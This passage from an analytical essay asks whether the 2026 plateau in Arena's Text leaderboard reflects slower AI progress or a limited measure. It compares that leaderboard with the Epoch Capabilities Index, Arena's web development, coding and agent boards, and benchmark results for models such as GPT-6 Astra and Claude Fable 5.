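A few thousand votes are a better guide to a model's score than any of these estimates. After 3,000 votes a score has a margin of about ±12, so its average error is about 5 points (author's arithmetic), less than half the error of the best simple forecast. Early scores can still change: CodeSOTA listed GPT-5.4 at 1485 ±9 after about 5,000 votes, and by May its score was 1477 ±5 after 17,146 votes. Developers who test a model anonymously on the site can have such a score before outsiders do, but if they publish only the best of many variants, that first score will be a few points too high.

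## Whether the slowdown is in the models or in the measure

Two readily available measures besides the Text Arena have not slowed, though they should have if AI models were improving more slowly than in 2024. A leading index of benchmark results rose as fast in the first half of 2026 as before. On Arena's web development board, the top score rose by 131 points between late August and late November 2026, while the chat score rose by 19.

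### An index built from benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on benchmark scores, not votes. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and a model gets a higher number for doing better on harder benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and few models are tested on the same ones. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score (author's arithmetic). The method links models through shared tests. If an old model was tested only on easy maths and a new one only on a hard test, the scores of a third model tested on both show how much harder the second test is.

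Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its index value, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The software estimates all three sets of numbers together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force progress to follow a straight line. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

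### Where the two records part

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record on the index has risen about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Record-setting models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the change at April 2024 and found a rise of about 15 points a year after that, so the recent rate depends little on where one splits the data.

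The four models that set records between February and June 2026 were all within 1.6 points of the line, but this is weak evidence because those models helped determine the line. A better check is the rise from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the last record of 2025, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model beat Fable 5 before September, and by late August the record was 2.5 points below the line, or about two months behind (author's arithmetic). GPT-6 Astra then set a new record, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio.

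The table compares the index with the Text Arena's top score on its present scale. The author calculated the rates.

| Period | Record on the index | Points per year | Text Arena top score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 126.2 to 126.5 | under 1 | 1276–1305 to 1314 | 10–43 |
| March 2024 to March 2025 | 126.5 to 142.7 | 16 | 1314 to 1441 | 127 |
| March 2025 to June 2026 | 142.7 to 162.5 | 16 | 1441 to 1504 | 52 |

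Both measures were nearly flat until spring 2024 and then rose quickly. They differ only in the last period, when the index kept its pace and the arena score's rate of increase fell by more than half, from 127 to 52. The cut-off date affects this comparison somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the index record to 144.6 ten days after the March 2025 cut-off, and including it changes the index's last two rates to 18 and 15. That is still a much smaller drop than the arena score's.

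Anthropic's models also rose on the index without rising on the arena between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 155.0, 155.9, 157.7 and 161.6 on the index, and 1503, 1501, 1482 and about 1493 on the arena. Fable 5 was 7.5 index points above Opus 4.6, about half a year of progress at the usual rate, but only 1 arena point above it. The smaller steps on the index are within its margins of error, but the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is not, since their 90% intervals don't overlap.

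### Why index points don't convert into arena points

Arena scores rose about 8 points for each index point in the year to March 2025, and about 3 points for each index point after that (author's arithmetic). Neither ratio is a fixed rate for converting index points into arena points.

A 100-point lead in the arena corresponds to 64% of the votes, wherever the two models are on the scale. The effect of an index point on a benchmark score varies, because each benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (machine learning on unusual tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

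An arena gap also depends on how hard the questions are for the two models. Suppose that voters always recognize a correct answer and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the older model answers a share $p_1$ of questions correctly and the newer one $p_2$, the newer one wins

$$P = \frac{1 + p_2 - p_1}{2}$$

of the votes. The table applies this to a newer model that is 14 index points ahead, or one year of progress. All the values are the author's arithmetic.

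| Questions | Older model correct | Newer model correct | Newer model's vote share | Gap in arena points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML's slope, medium difficulty for the older model | 50% | 75% | 63% | 90 |
| ARC-AGI's slope, medium difficulty for the older model | 50% | 95% | 72% | 168 |
| ARC-AGI's slope, easy for the older model | 95% | 99.7% | 52% | 16 |

So the same year of progress on the index could raise scores on a voting site by 16 points or by 168, or by almost nothing if the questions were easier still. The index can therefore rise steadily while gains on the Text Arena shrink, as long as visitors' questions don't get harder as fast as the models improve.

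### Could the steady index be an artefact?

The index itself may be flawed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the index's points are equal steps only by assumption. The formula gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, and a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

The essay's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so adding them gives those strengths more weight in a general index. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. This fits the explanation, though the essay calls the evidence far from conclusive. By the same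 argument, progress that was slowing down could still appear as a straight line if the new tests happened to offset the slowdown.

Scores from a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, show how much the choice of tests can affect the measured gain between generations. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian company noze, lists Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, 0.3 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.5 below Claude Fable 5.1. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) used on 9 September, Astra scored 53, which was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

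Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models beat the formula's predictions on software repair and fell short of them on a test with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four skills for a similar reason.

The objections weaken the claim that progress doubled in 2024 more than the claim that it continued in 2026. Still, showing that the Text Arena is missing progress requires a second measure that doesn't rely on benchmark designers.

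### Arena's web development board

Arena's web development board is such a measure. It ranks models by the web pages and applications they build, using human votes and the same kind of rating as the Text Arena. The two boards share many models.

Mehr News (2026) reported both leaderboards for 21 August 2026, and IT之家 reported them for 23–29 November. The table adds one older model per leaderboard to check whether the scale moved.

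| Board | Leader in August | Leader in November | Gain | Older model | Its score in August | Its score in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | Claude Opus 5, 1691 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | 131 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 1669 | 1671 |
| Text | Claude Fable 5, 1508 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | 19 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1504 | 1503 |

The older models' scores hardly moved, so a shift in the scale does not explain the gains. Kimi K3, also on the web board, lost 16 points, but measuring the leader's gain relative to it would make that gain larger. The November leader on the web board should win about 68% of votes against the August leader, and the corresponding figure on the text board is 53%. By the formula for the largest possible lead, at least 36% of web tasks must separate the two leaders, compared with about 5% of chat prompts (author's arithmetic).

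The web score also rises in steps. Most of the gain came with Claude Opus 5.5, which Arena added to the web board on 23 September and which had 1813 by mid-October. The top score has risen only 9 points since. A comparison starting in October would show a plateau on both boards, so the gain of 131 points in three months is no basis for a yearly rate.

The score difference between successive models avoids this problem. On the web board for 12–18 October, published by ITHome (IT之家, 2026), Opus 5.5 scored 122 points above Opus 5, with both at their "Max" setting. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points. On the text board, the difference between the two models was about 14 points (author's arithmetic).

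### What else could explain the gap

The large gaps appear on hard tasks where the model has to build something the voter can use. A request for a working application can go wrong in many ways, and a voter can see a broken button without knowing how to program. Programming prompts alone don't produce such gaps. Arena's coding category ranks models on programming prompts in ordinary chat, and its leader went from 1552 in August to 1562 ±17 in October, a gain within the margin of error. In October its first and tenth places were 22 points apart, about the same as on the text board.

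Longer running time may account for some of the gain. On the October web board, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1774 at "xHigh" and 1715 at "High", a difference of 59 points. Such settings matter much less on the text board. The two web leaders in the table both ran at high settings, but a newer model may do more work under a similar label.

Some models are also entered with their own software. For instance, the web score for GPT-5.6 Sol is for a version that used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Such software can find and fix errors before the voter sees the page, so a score partly reflects the tool.

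Developers may also have worked harder on web development than on chat, and they can tune models for voters on the web board too. If so, the web board would overstate general progress, just as the text board may understate it. The web leader had only 2,159 votes and a margin of ±15. Choosing the best of several variants could add perhaps 10 points by luck, but not 131.

ITHome warns readers not to compare scores across boards, since each board is fitted separately, with its own voters and tasks. A web score of 1822, for example, is not "higher" than a text score of 1527. Readers can still compare how often a new leader beats an old one on each board, but those rates come from different people asking for different things.

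### GPT-6 Astra on four boards

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did very well on hard reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. MindStudio reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard interface.

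On the text board in mid-October, Astra was outside the top ten. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the opposite profile.

| Arena board, 12–18 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Text | below 10th place, so at most 1494 | 1st, 1525 ±9 |
| Coding prompts in chat | 9th, 1542 ±12 | 1st, 1562 ±17 |
| Web development | 2nd, 1786 ±11 | 9th, 1678 ±15 |
| Agents | 2nd, 13.1% ±2.4 | 7th, 9.3% ±2.4 |

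Argon should win at least 54% of chat votes against Astra, and Astra should win about 65% of web votes against Argon (author's arithmetic). Arena's changelog lists Astra at its "Max" setting on both boards, so Astra did not run with less effort in chat.

The agent board estimates how much a model improves the results of long tasks, using signals such as whether the user confirms success and how the model responds to corrections, rather than votes between pairs of answers. Astra's lead over Argon on this board is barely larger than its margin of error. The board also can't show a trend over these months, because Arena redefined two of its signals on 30 September and 12 October.

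Astra's gain over its predecessor is also much larger on the web board than on the text board. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1482 on the text board in August, so Astra gained at most 12 points there. On the web board, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1619 and Astra scored 1786 in October and 1764 in late November, a gain of 145 to 167 points (author's arithmetic). The two web entries differ in their settings and software, so not all of this gain is due to the model, but the model's share would have to be very small to match the text result.

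Astra's strengths are far from everyday chat, which makes it a favourable example for people who think the Text Arena misses progress. Argon shows that the chat score can still rise when a model suits the leaderboard, so part of the 2026 plateau may come from what developers chose to improve.

### A small gain may be the right answer

Someone could accept all these figures and still defend the Text Arena. Its visitors mostly ask for explanations, advice, drafts and code snippets. If they can hardly tell Astra's answers from the previous model's, the upgrade was worth little to them, and a 100-point rise in its score would be misleading. The benchmark records are consistent with this, since few visitors need research-level mathematics.

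The gains that OpenAI describes support this view. OpenAI says that Astra can fill out forms, update customer records and test websites. It also says that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who does such work all day would notice the difference, but someone who votes after reading one answer in a chat window would not see it.

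Epoch AI's research is also consistent with a real slowdown in chat. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures by repeatedly fitting each curve to early data and predicting the later data. Growth sped up on three measures when reasoning models arrived: the capabilities index, a maths index, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

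All three faster measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train a model on millions of checked attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks without such checks. These include advice, explanation and conversation, which make up much of what people bring to Arena. Models may therefore really have improved more slowly at these tasks. If so, the Text Arena scores are accurate for the tasks they cover, and the mistake is to treat them as a measure of AI progress in general.

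The Expert category counts against this view. Voters there see large differences between models that are nearly tied in general chat, so at least some people who use a chat window benefit from progress that the top score doesn't show.
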